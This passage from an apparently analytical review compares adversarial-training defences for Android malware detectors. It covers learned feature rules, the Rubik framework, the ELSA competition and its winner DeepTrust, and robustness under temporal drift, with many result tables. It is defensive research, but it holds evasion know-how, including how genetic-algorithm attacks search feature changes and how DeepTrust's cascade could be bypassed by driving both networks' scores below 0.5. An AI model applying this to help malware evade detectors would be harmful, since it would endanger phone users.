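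The rules can also be too strict. Bostani reports results for the features that two attacks added to evade a Drebin neural network. On average, 73.8% of the features from transplantation, the realistic attack, satisfied the rules, compared with 44.6% of those from an unrestricted gradient search. The rules separate the two attacks, but about a quarter of the transplanted features broke them. The researchers acknowledge that rules learned from a limited set of apps cover only part of what is possible.

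DroidBreaker can add a single web address to an app without the features that usually accompany it, and most of the apps it modifies still work. The learned rules describe what ordinary apps look like, so training on them may not prepare a detector for an attacker whose apps work but don't look ordinary.

The researchers also used the rules as a filter that flags an app if fewer than 92% of its features satisfy them. The filter caught 97.5% of the malware altered by GenDroid and 95.2% of the malware altered by ShadowDroid, both query-based attacks, and 75.4% of the malware altered by Grosse and colleagues' method. But its false positive rate was 4.3% to 6.9%, at least ten times the 0.4% rate of the neural network it was meant to protect. All three attacks also ignore dependencies between features, so they are the easiest for such a filter to catch.

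### Robustness and clean cost on four detectors

For the main test of the rules, the researchers trained four neural networks that use different features. They used about 122,000 apps from the 2020 transplantation dataset for training and 30,000 for testing, 5,000 of them malicious. In each training pass, they altered half of the training malware. They then tested each network against white-box transplantation on malware it had caught before the attack. All figures are averages over five training runs.

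| Features the network reads | Clean detection, ordinary training | Clean detection, arbitrary vectors | Clean detection, learned rules | Still detected after attack, arbitrary vectors | Still detected after attack, learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 92.7% |
| DroidAPIMiner (API calls) | 77.2% | 76.1% | 75.1% | 25.4% | 59.9% |
| RAMDA (API calls, intents and permissions) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 53.5% | 73.5% |
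| R-PackDroid (how often an app uses each class of API) | 80.4% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 20.4% | 28.5% |

Training with the learned rules gave more robustness in all four cases, and beat a more refined method that allows larger changes to some features than to others. It lowered detection of unaltered malware by at most 2.4 percentage points. False positive rates stayed between 0.4% and 1.1%, whereas PAD's had risen to several times those of an ordinary network. If an attacker altered every malicious app, the Drebin network would still detect about 75% of the malware after training with the learned rules, and 66% after training with arbitrary vectors.

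These results apply to an attack that could add at most 30 features against the Drebin network, 6 against DroidAPIMiner and 15 against the other two. The researchers set these limits at the average numbers that a successful attack needed against the unhardened networks. Limits set at the average stop many attacks early, and even the unhardened Drebin network withstood 51.6% of attacks. The 2020 attack had no limit on added features.

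The clean cost also grew on newer apps. The researchers tested the Drebin networks again on apps from 2020 to 2022.

| Training of the Drebin network | Accuracy on older apps | Accuracy on newer apps | Newer malware still detected after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 89.1% | 32.0% |
| Arbitrary vectors | 96.2% | 88.1% | 73.2% |
| Larger changes to some features | 96.5% | 86.7% | 77.4% |
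| Learned rules | 96.3% | 85.2% | 80.2% |

Hardening made almost no difference to accuracy on the older apps. On the newer ones, accuracy fell as robustness rose, and using the learned rules lowered it by 3.9 points, a loss that tests on the older apps alone would not have shown.

### What the 77.9% measures

The abstract of Bostani and colleagues' article reports a 77.9% improvement in robustness against unknown transformations, with training up to 70 times faster than on real altered apps. Both figures come from another experiment, in which the researchers retrained the linear Drebin SVM once on altered malware. They collected pieces of benign code but let the realistic training attack use only some of them. They then attacked 500 malicious apps twice, first with those pieces and then with the whole collection.

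| Training examples | Number | Retraining time | Still detected, pieces used in training | Still detected, all pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanted apps | 500 | 110,543 s | 95.6% | 5.0% |
| Vectors with learned rules | 500 | 224 s | 94.2% | 20.8% |
| Vectors without rules | 500 | 187 s | 83.2% | 14.8% |
| Vectors with learned rules | about 10,000 | 1,559 s | 100.0% | 82.9% |
| Vectors without rules | about 10,000 | 952 s | 85.4% | 37.4% |

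The 77.9% is a gain in percentage points, the difference between 82.9% and 5.0%. It comes from comparing about 10,000 examples with 500. With 500 examples each, the gain is 15.8 points, so most of the improvement came from using twenty times as many examples, which is possible because vectors take so little time to make.

With about 10,000 vectors in each training set, the rules raised the share of malware still detected from 37.4% to 82.9%. With 500, they raised it by only six points, and even vectors without rules did better than transplanted apps. In this test, variety mattered at least as much as realism. A detector trained on 500 real transplants learned to recognise those particular pieces of code and failed almost completely when the attacker used different ones.

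"Unknown transformations" here means new pieces of code added by the same transplantation attack. The vector-based training could use any feature on the list, so it may already have covered the features in the withheld pieces. The result is good evidence that such training generalises to new pieces of code, but it doesn't show how well it would work against a different attack.

A smaller doubt is that the reported 82.9% also appears in Bostani's comparison of ways to group features. In that comparison, the attack targeted the original SVM and the researchers only checked whether the altered apps also evaded the retrained one, which is an easier test for the defence. The match could be a coincidence, but one of the descriptions may also be wrong.

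The vectors were faster, but how much faster depends on whether preparation time is included. Without it, they were about 71 times faster (1,559 seconds against 110,543). Calculating the correlations between Drebin's features took more than ten additional hours, and adding only that time would reduce the ratio to about three. But collecting some 500 pieces of code for transplantation can take more than a week. With preparation included on both sides, the vectors were roughly twenty times faster.

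Clean accuracy stayed between 96.6% and 96.7% in every row. Because the test set had 25,000 benign apps and 5,000 malicious ones, accuracy is a poor measure of missed malware. A detector could miss 125 more malicious apps, a loss of 2.5 percentage points in detection, and keep the same accuracy by raising 125 fewer false alarms.

### Rubik: when realistic examples help

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* examines the conditions under which adversarial training works. It introduces Rubik, a framework for changing one part of the training at a time.

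| What they varied | Options |
|---|---|
| Data | About 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, or 323,000 from 2012 to 2018 |
| Features | 10,000 Drebin features, or 379 RAMDA features |
| Model | Linear SVM, shallow decision tree or neural network |
| Attack used in training | Two gradient attacks on vectors (PGD and JSMA), or two realistic attacks (the 2020 transplantation attack and EvadeDroid) |
| Perturbation budget in training | 5 to 100 features, with some tests up to 800 |
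| Share of training malware altered | 10% to 100% |

PGD produces vectors that the model classifies as benign with high confidence, while JSMA tends to stop closer to the decision boundary. Covering every combination would have required training nearly 27,000 models. The team trained just over 1,000, which took more than six months. It used the two realistic attacks in training only on the smaller dataset, where it altered half the malware and used one budget for each combination of model, features and attack.

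The team measured robustness by attacking 1,000 malicious apps that each model had detected, using transplantation and EvadeDroid with the same budget as in training. The neural network with Drebin features gave the clearest result. The figures are the robustness it gained from training.

| Attack used in training | Against transplantation | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Transplantation | 63.6% | 0.3% |
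| JSMA (altered vectors) | 59.3% | 48.4% |

Training on examples from one realistic attack gave almost no protection against another, but training on vectors that an app might not be able to produce protected against both.

Bostani's description of EvadeDroid suggests a reason. Both attacks insert code with the same tool, which originally collected only code built around screens and web addresses. EvadeDroid's developers extended it to collect API calls. A network that learns to give less weight to screens and addresses common in benign apps may learn nothing about API calls. JSMA can change any feature that moves the detector's score, so its examples probably cover more of what either attack uses.

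The results with RAMDA's features fit this explanation. According to McFadden and colleagues, RAMDA uses API calls, intents and permissions, but not component names or web addresses. The two attacks therefore have fewer ways to differ, and training on EvadeDroid made the neural network and the decision tree strongly resistant to transplantation as well. For the linear SVM, training on EvadeDroid gave 31.7% robustness against transplantation with RAMDA's features, but only 0.5% with Drebin's.

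Bostani and colleagues also compared the features that the training examples changed with those that the attacks changed. Models held up best when the two sets overlapped. This supports their main conclusion that realizable examples help only if they cover the features a later attack will use. A short, dense feature list makes such coverage easier.

### How the model changes the cost

The table gives F1 on unaltered apps, in percent. The perturbation budgets differ between rows but not within them.

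| Features | Model | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | Transplantation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Neural network | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| | Linear SVM | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| | Decision tree | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| | Linear SVM | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| | Decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

Neural networks lost little when trained on examples from any of the attacks. The linear SVM lost up to 19.5 points when trained on PGD examples and at most one when trained on transplantation examples. A linear model has a single weight per feature, so correcting its score for one altered app also changes the score of every other app with the same features. This can undo earlier corrections, which the researchers call forgetting. A neural network can treat the same feature differently depending on what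 else the app contains.

Transplantation hurt performance on unaltered apps less, but for the SVM this is partly because it changed the detector so little. The SVM kept its F1 at 85%, but with Drebin's features it gained far less robustness from realistic training than the neural network did.

The more aggressive examples were not reliably better either. Half of the 240 models trained with JSMA on the smaller dataset were more robust than their PGD counterparts. Altering a larger share of the malware often helped neural networks. It also raised the linear SVM's robustness above 60% with Drebin's features, but made it perform much worse on unaltered apps. Perturbation budgets above about 90 features brought little or no benefit and sometimes did harm.

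The Rubik team therefore recommends neural networks, and advises against adversarial training for linear models unless the changes are small or the examples lie close to the boundary. A linear SVM did reach 82.9% in the *Level Up* experiment without losing accuracy, but it learned from about 10,000 varied, plausible vectors and faced only transplantation. The obvious next step is to test that SVM against EvadeDroid, given Rubik's 0.3% result.

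### Four mistakes in testing

The Rubik team also names four assumptions that can make a test of a hardened detector misleading. One is that the share of altered malware a detector still flags shows how well its training worked. Some models resist many attacks before any hardening. The team proposes relative robustness, the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

relative robustness = (hardened − original) / (100 − original) × 100

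If training raises one detector from 60% to 80% and another from 20% to 50%, the second gains more points, but the first achieves 50% of its possible improvement and the second only 37.5%. Comparing these shares of possible improvement is a fair way to compare training methods. Someone choosing a detector should still look at the final 80% and 50%, because they show how much malware gets through.

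A white-box attack isn't necessarily the worst case. In most cases, neural networks trained with PGD resisted EvadeDroid less well than they resisted white-box transplantation, although EvadeDroid used no knowledge of the model. The white-box attacker knew the weights but had a different set of code to insert. This result doesn't refute Kerckhoffs's principle, because knowledge can't hurt an attacker who has the same options. A white-box test covers only the changes its attack can make, so testers need several attacks that make different changes.

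The advice on randomness is less convincing. The team found that F1 could vary between runs with identical settings, and recommends fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. In Rubik's tests, a decision tree trained with PGD on RAMDA features withstood 58.1% of transplantation attacks at a budget of 50 features, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. The team uses this drop to argue that a smooth decision boundary doesn't guarantee robustness, since the smoothness hardly changed, but with one run per setting, the drop may be due to chance. Testing fewer settings with about five seeds each would be more informative than testing twenty settings once.

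The last mistake, according to the Rubik team, is to accept an attack as realistic just because the altered app still works. The team also requires that preprocessing can't undo the change, a condition that Scano and colleagues reject. However, Rubik's own experiments did not execute any malicious code, so nobody checked whether the altered apps worked. Testing a model's robustness took about 780 seconds for 1,000 apps, less than a second each, whereas building one altered app takes more than 200 seconds, so the team must have calculated the changes to the feature vectors in advance and not built the apps.

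### Changes that the training left out

All the realistic attacks in these experiments add code and leave the malware's own features in place. DroidBreaker can also hide features such as API calls. A detector trained only on additions may have learned to give more weight to the malicious features that remain, because they distinguish altered malware from benign apps. Hiding those features could then make it miss more malware than an unhardened detector would. Also training on malware with hidden features might prevent this, but those examples' feature vectors would lie closer to benign apps and would probably cause more false alarms.

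If attackers could only add features, Herzog and colleagues' monotonic detectors would be the safer choice, because adversarial training has to anticipate what attackers will add. However, adversarial training only slightly reduces a neural network's performance on unaltered apps from the same period as its training data.

Neither of the two most relevant studies from 2026 combined detectors trained on altered malware with a check that the attacking apps still behaved as before. Scano and colleagues compared the behaviour of altered apps with that of the originals, but the detectors they attacked in those tests (Drebin, Sec-SVM and APIGraph) had not learned from altered malware. In a study with 379,680 attack evaluations, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors by combining adversarial training with active learning, in which analysts regularly label selected new apps and the detector learns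 from them. They report that the combination keeps the robustness of adversarial training and the performance over time of active learning, which would address the loss on newer apps in the *Level Up* experiment. But they did not check whether the altered apps still behaved like the originals.

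## The ELSA competition: robustness at a fixed false positive rate

Each of the experiments so far used its own data, attacks and thresholds, so detectors from different papers are hard to compare. Several of the hardened networks also raised far more false alarms than ordinary ones. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network funded by the European Union, addressed both problems with a shared benchmark. All entrants train on the same apps and face the same attacks. In the two tracks that involve attacks, a detector must keep its false positive rate at or below 1% to qualify.

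ELSA's benchmark platform has been running since June 2023, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Sotgiu, Pintor, Demontis and Biggio, all at the University of Cagliari, turned its Android benchmark into a competition at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, in April 2025. Demontis and Biggio had helped to design Sec-SVM, which the competition used as a baseline alongside Drebin.

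### Three tracks

| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Up to 25, 50 or 100 features in the vector | The app itself, up to 100 features | Nothing, but the apps get newer |
| What the attacker knows | The Drebin features and the detector's score | The score only | No attacker |
| Features the detector may use | Drebin's, or some of them | Any | Any |
| False positive limit | 1% | 1% | None |
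| What decides the winner | Detection rate at 100 changes | Detection rate at 100 changes | F1 averaged over four periods |

The training set and the test apps for Tracks 1 and 2 are the ELSA data that Scano and colleagues later used. The training set has nine benign apps for every malicious one. The 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious test apps are more recent than the training apps, so the detectors face newer malware as well as an attack. Track 3 has four test sets of 25,000 apps each, the first from 2020 and the last from 2021 to 2022.

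On 5,000 benign apps, the limit allows 50 false alarms. PAD, AT-MaxMA and Li and Li's ensembles had false positive rates of 2.4% to 8.8% in their designers' own tests, and none would have qualified at those rates. Detectors that qualify can still have different false positive rates. One that raises 49 false alarms has an advantage over one that raises 20, because it flags apps more readily.

Both attacks use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random sets of changes, keeps those that lower the malware score most, and combines and varies them. In Track 1, the first candidates come from features of benign apps, and the search can add any feature but remove only certain types. In Track 2, the search makes changes such as adding a permission or renaming a screen, after discarding those that stop the app from rebuilding. This step does not ensure that every altered app works, although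 the paper on DeepTrust, the competition's best-known entry, says it does. The 2026 retest showed that an altered app can rebuild and install but still fail to run.

The organisers asked entrants to run the evaluation code themselves and submit the results, according to ELLIS's official announcement, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. Entrants therefore had access to the attacks while designing their detectors.

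### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

Daniel Pulido-Cortázar, Daniel Gibert and Felip Manyà won Track 1 with DeepTrust. Like Li and Li's ensembles, DeepTrust contains several neural networks, but it queries them in a fixed order and takes its answer from only one of them instead of averaging their scores.

*DeepTrust* describes two networks that have the same structure but are trained differently. Both learn from feature vectors altered by a gradient attack. The first, SAdvNet, reuses each batch of training apps ten times, each time with new changes to up to 100 features. The second, wAdvNet, reuses each batch only twice, with up to 75 changes, and raises fewer false alarms.

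SAdvNet also learns from softened labels. Its target for an app is halfway between the true label and the score from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. If the forest gives a malicious app 0.6, the target is 0.8 instead of 1. This keeps the network from becoming overconfident.

Each network's score runs from 0 to 1. Write s for SAdvNet's score and w for wAdvNet's. DeepTrust then proceeds as follows:

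1. If s is at least 0.78, it returns s and flags the app.
2. Otherwise, if w is at least 0.5, it returns w and flags the app.
3. If w is below 0.5, it consults an anomaly detector trained on wAdvNet's internal representation of benign apps. If the anomaly detector's output is at least 0.5, DeepTrust returns w and the app passes.
4. Otherwise, it returns s after all, and flags the app if s is at least 0.5.

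An invented example shows how this can mislead a search with access only to the returned score. The anomaly detector's output is below 0.5 in the last two rows.

| Version of the app | s | w | Score returned | Average of s and w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| After several changes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| After one more change | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
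| After many more changes | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Both networks misled | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The change in the third row lowers both networks' scores. But because s has dropped below 0.78, DeepTrust now returns wAdvNet's score, and the result rises from 0.80 to 0.90. A genetic algorithm would probably discard this change. If DeepTrust returned the average, the score would fall from 0.86 to 0.82 and the search would continue in the right direction.

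The cascade also needs networks that make different mistakes, because the second step catches nothing if the changes that mislead SAdvNet also mislead wAdvNet. The designers therefore varied the training and measured how closely different networks' scores correlated with those of a plain network. The correlations were 0.82 and 0.87 for two adversarially trained networks, but 0.93 and 0.97 for two trained only on softened labels. The designers then combined each network with the plain one. The table shows detection rates in percent for the two adversarially trained networks, A and B.

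| Detector | False positive rate | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| A alone | 1.1 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| A and plain, in a cascade | 1.7 | 40.1 | 19.5 | 10.6 |
| A and plain, averaged | 0.5 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 5.8 |
| B alone | 1.6 | 37.7 | 17.6 | 9.6 |
| B and plain, in a cascade | 1.2 | 37.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 |
| B and plain, averaged | 0.4 | 21.7 | 13.8 | 6.7 |

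The designers relaxed the 1% limit for this experiment, which makes some of the comparisons unfair. The cascade with A detected nearly nine points more than A alone at 25 changes, but it also raised about 50% more false alarms. The averaged pairs flagged fewer apps of every kind, so a lower threshold might have closed part of the gap. The comparison with B is fairer, because the cascade with B raised fewer false alarms than B alone and still detected 3.5 points more at 50 changes, though it made little difference at 25 or 100. Most of the robustness in this experiment came from adversarial training.

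### Results on altered vectors and altered apps

The next table combines results from Tracks 1 and 2, in percent. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from data in chronological order and imitates its previous version wherever that version was right. SVM-CB is the weight-clipping detector mentioned earlier.

| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes to the vector | 50 changes | 100 changes | Up to 100 changes to the app |
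|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| Drebin | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| SAdvNet alone | 1.70 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 | not reported |
| wAdvNet alone | 0.44 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | not reported |

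(DeepTrust was not an official entrant in Track 2, and neither network entered the competition alone.)

At 100 changes, DeepTrust caught 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps, 266% more than the 68 that Sec-SVM caught. DeepTrust was clearly the best detector, but it still missed about four fifths of the malware.

DeepTrust also raised 49 of the 50 false alarms permitted, while Sec-SVM raised 22. The 95% confidence interval for DeepTrust's true false positive rate is roughly 0.7% to 1.3%, so a different sample of benign apps could have disqualified it. A lower threshold would have let Sec-SVM catch some more altered malware, though probably not enough to match DeepTrust.

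wAdvNet and Sec-SVM had the same false positive rate and nearly the same detection rate without an attack, which makes them a rare matched pair. At 25 changes wAdvNet was two points ahead, and at 50 and 100 it was one point behind. Against this attack, a mildly hardened neural network was thus no better than a linear model with limited weights. SAdvNet was much more robust than either at 25 changes, but raised too many false alarms to qualify. Combining the two networks cut its false alarms from 85 to 49 and raised detection at 50 and 100 changes by more than seven points, a larger benefit than in the experiment with networks A and B.

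The rankings on vectors (Track 1) and on real apps (Track 2) differ mainly because of C-PCT. It came fourth of the five detectors on vectors, where it detected almost no malware after 100 changes, but it won the official real-app track by detecting 35.8% of the altered malware. Sec-SVM ranked above C-PCT in Track 1 but detected only a third as much altered malware in Track 2. On unaltered malware, C-PCT was by far the worst of the five.

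DeepTrust lost only 8 of the 979 malicious apps it had detected before the real-app attack. (The introduction to *DeepTrust* gives its lead over C-PCT in this track as 217%, but 77.7% is 117% more than 35.8%.)

### What the real-app score measures

An attack lets three quarters of the malware that DeepTrust detects evade it when the attack changes feature vectors, but less than 1% when it changes the apps themselves. One possible explanation is that almost none of the successful vectors correspond to an app that the attacker could build. DroidBreaker's results make this doubtful, although the comparison between vectors and real apps covered only linear detectors.

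Alternatively, the search may have failed. Each candidate in Track 2 is a rebuilt app that the whole detector has to process, so the attack probably tries far fewer candidates than in Track 1. It still evaded Drebin with 95% of the detected malware and Sec-SVM with 84%. Scano and colleagues later reached about 95% against both on ELSA's data, with a budget of 300 changes. The competition's attack works well on linear models, where every useful change lowers the score by a predictable amount. It did worse against both neural networks in the track, C-PCT and DeepTrust, and worst against the one whose returned score can rise when the attacker makes progress.

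DeepTrust's designers also tuned it against the competition's own Track 1 attack. They chose the settings for adversarial training by maximising

J = max(0, 1 − FPR/0.05) × (D₀ × D₂₅ × D₅₀ × D₁₀₀)^(1/4)

where FPR is the false positive rate and D₂₅, for example, is the detection rate after 25 changes. They calculated J on apps held back from the training data, and then set the thresholds of the cascade by hand. The rules allowed this, and any sensible entrant would do the same. But it means that the Track 1 score shows how DeepTrust does against an attack its designers had prepared for.

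A white-box attacker could ignore the returned score and watch s and w separately. Under the cascade's rules, an app always passes if both are below 0.5, because DeepTrust returns w in step 3 and s in step 4, and either would be too low to flag the app. The attacker therefore does not need to defeat the anomaly detector or predict which network's score will be returned. The designers argue that using SAdvNet twice forces the attacker to adapt a third time, but it only requires s to fall below 0.5 rather than merely below 0.78.

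It may still be hard to fool two adversarially trained networks at once. SAdvNet alone kept a detection rate of 47% at 25 changes, so part of DeepTrust's robustness would probably survive an attack designed for the cascade. How much is unknown, because nobody seems to have published such an attack, and Scano and colleagues did not test DeepTrust. PAD is a discouraging precedent, because it lost most of its protection once the attacker knew about its second network. Nobody seems to have published results from a later edition of the competition in which DeepTrust faced a stronger attack, either.

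### Robustness as the malware changes

Detectors lose accuracy over time even if nobody attacks them. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found that accuracy clearly declined on a multi-year benchmark of Android malware. Detectors that combined several kinds of features did better over long time gaps than those using the best single kind, but the different kinds agreed less over time.

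Track 3 measured this decline without an attack. Its score averages F1 over the four periods, and Drebin came first with 0.793. DeepTrust scored 0.782, Sec-SVM 0.771 and C-PCT 0.616. Hardening therefore lowered the scores of DeepTrust and Sec-SVM only a little as the apps got newer. SVM-CB, designed to withstand such change, scored slightly lower than both, at 0.760.

These results don't show whether a detector that resists evasion this year will resist it next year. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), by researchers at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida, addresses that question with KronoDroid, a dataset covering 2008 to 2020. One part has about 64,000 apps run on an emulator, and the other about 78,000 run on real phones. The researchers trained seven kinds of model, from random forests to recurrent neural networks, on either 166 permissions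 and intents or counts of 288 system calls recorded while the app ran.

The researchers trained models on one year of apps and tested them on each later year, then repeated the test with models trained on all the years so far. They attacked by altering feature vectors to mislead a simple stand-in model, then giving the altered vectors to the real one. The attack on permissions and intents could change at most nine features and typically changed four or five. A second attack had no effect on these features because rounding them back to 0 or 1 undid every change, and the researchers rightly did not count that as robustness.

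Accuracy under attack fell as the gap between training and testing grew. For permissions and intents, the rank correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy was 0.76 on the emulator data and 0.69 on the phone data, where 1 would mean a longer gap always brought a larger loss. The table shows the results for these features, and its last column gives the fall in accuracy under attack compared with a test on apps from the training year.

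| Data | Training apps | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 10.5 |
| | Last three years | 80.7% | 50.8% | 10.5 |
| | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 3.6 |
| Phones | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 |
| | Last three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 6.8 |
| | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 |

On the phone data, retraining on all past years raised accuracy under attack by only two points, from 59.6% to 61.5%. The loss relative to apps from the training years shrank by eight points and nearly disappeared, but mostly because the retrained models were less accurate under attack on those earlier apps. The attack success rate rose from 18.2% to 23.6%. On the emulator data the gain was larger, at 6.5 points. Part of it came from having more training data, since training on a sample from all past years about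 the size of one year's data gave 53.9%.

Models that used system calls got worse when retrained on all past years. On the phone data, their accuracy dropped from 78.2% to 69.3% without an attack and from 77.3% to 66.6% under attack. The attack on these features succeeded less than 4% of the time in every setting, so nearly all of what the study counts as lost robustness here is ordinary ageing.

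The study's absolute figures are rough. By its own definitions, an accuracy of 86.1% and an attack success rate of 18.2% should leave at least 70% of the apps correctly classified, but the table gives 59.6%. Taking separate medians over many models and years could explain the mismatch. The researchers also appear to have altered benign apps along with malware, although attackers have no reason to make a harmless app look malicious. They acknowledge that they did not build any apps.

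They treat the changes between years as natural and the attack as something added afterwards. McFadden and colleagues point out that the two overlap, because malware authors keep adapting their apps to avoid detection. Some of the loss from one year to the next may therefore already come from successful evasion, and retraining on recent malware would teach a detector about changes attackers have actually made.

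None of the study's seven kinds of model had any protection against evasion, which is its main gap for judging defences. The study shows that ordinary detectors become easier to mislead as they age, but Sec-SVM or an adversarially trained network might age differently. Researchers could test this with ELSA's data, because Track 3 already sorts the newer apps into four periods, and the attacks from the other two tracks could be run on each.
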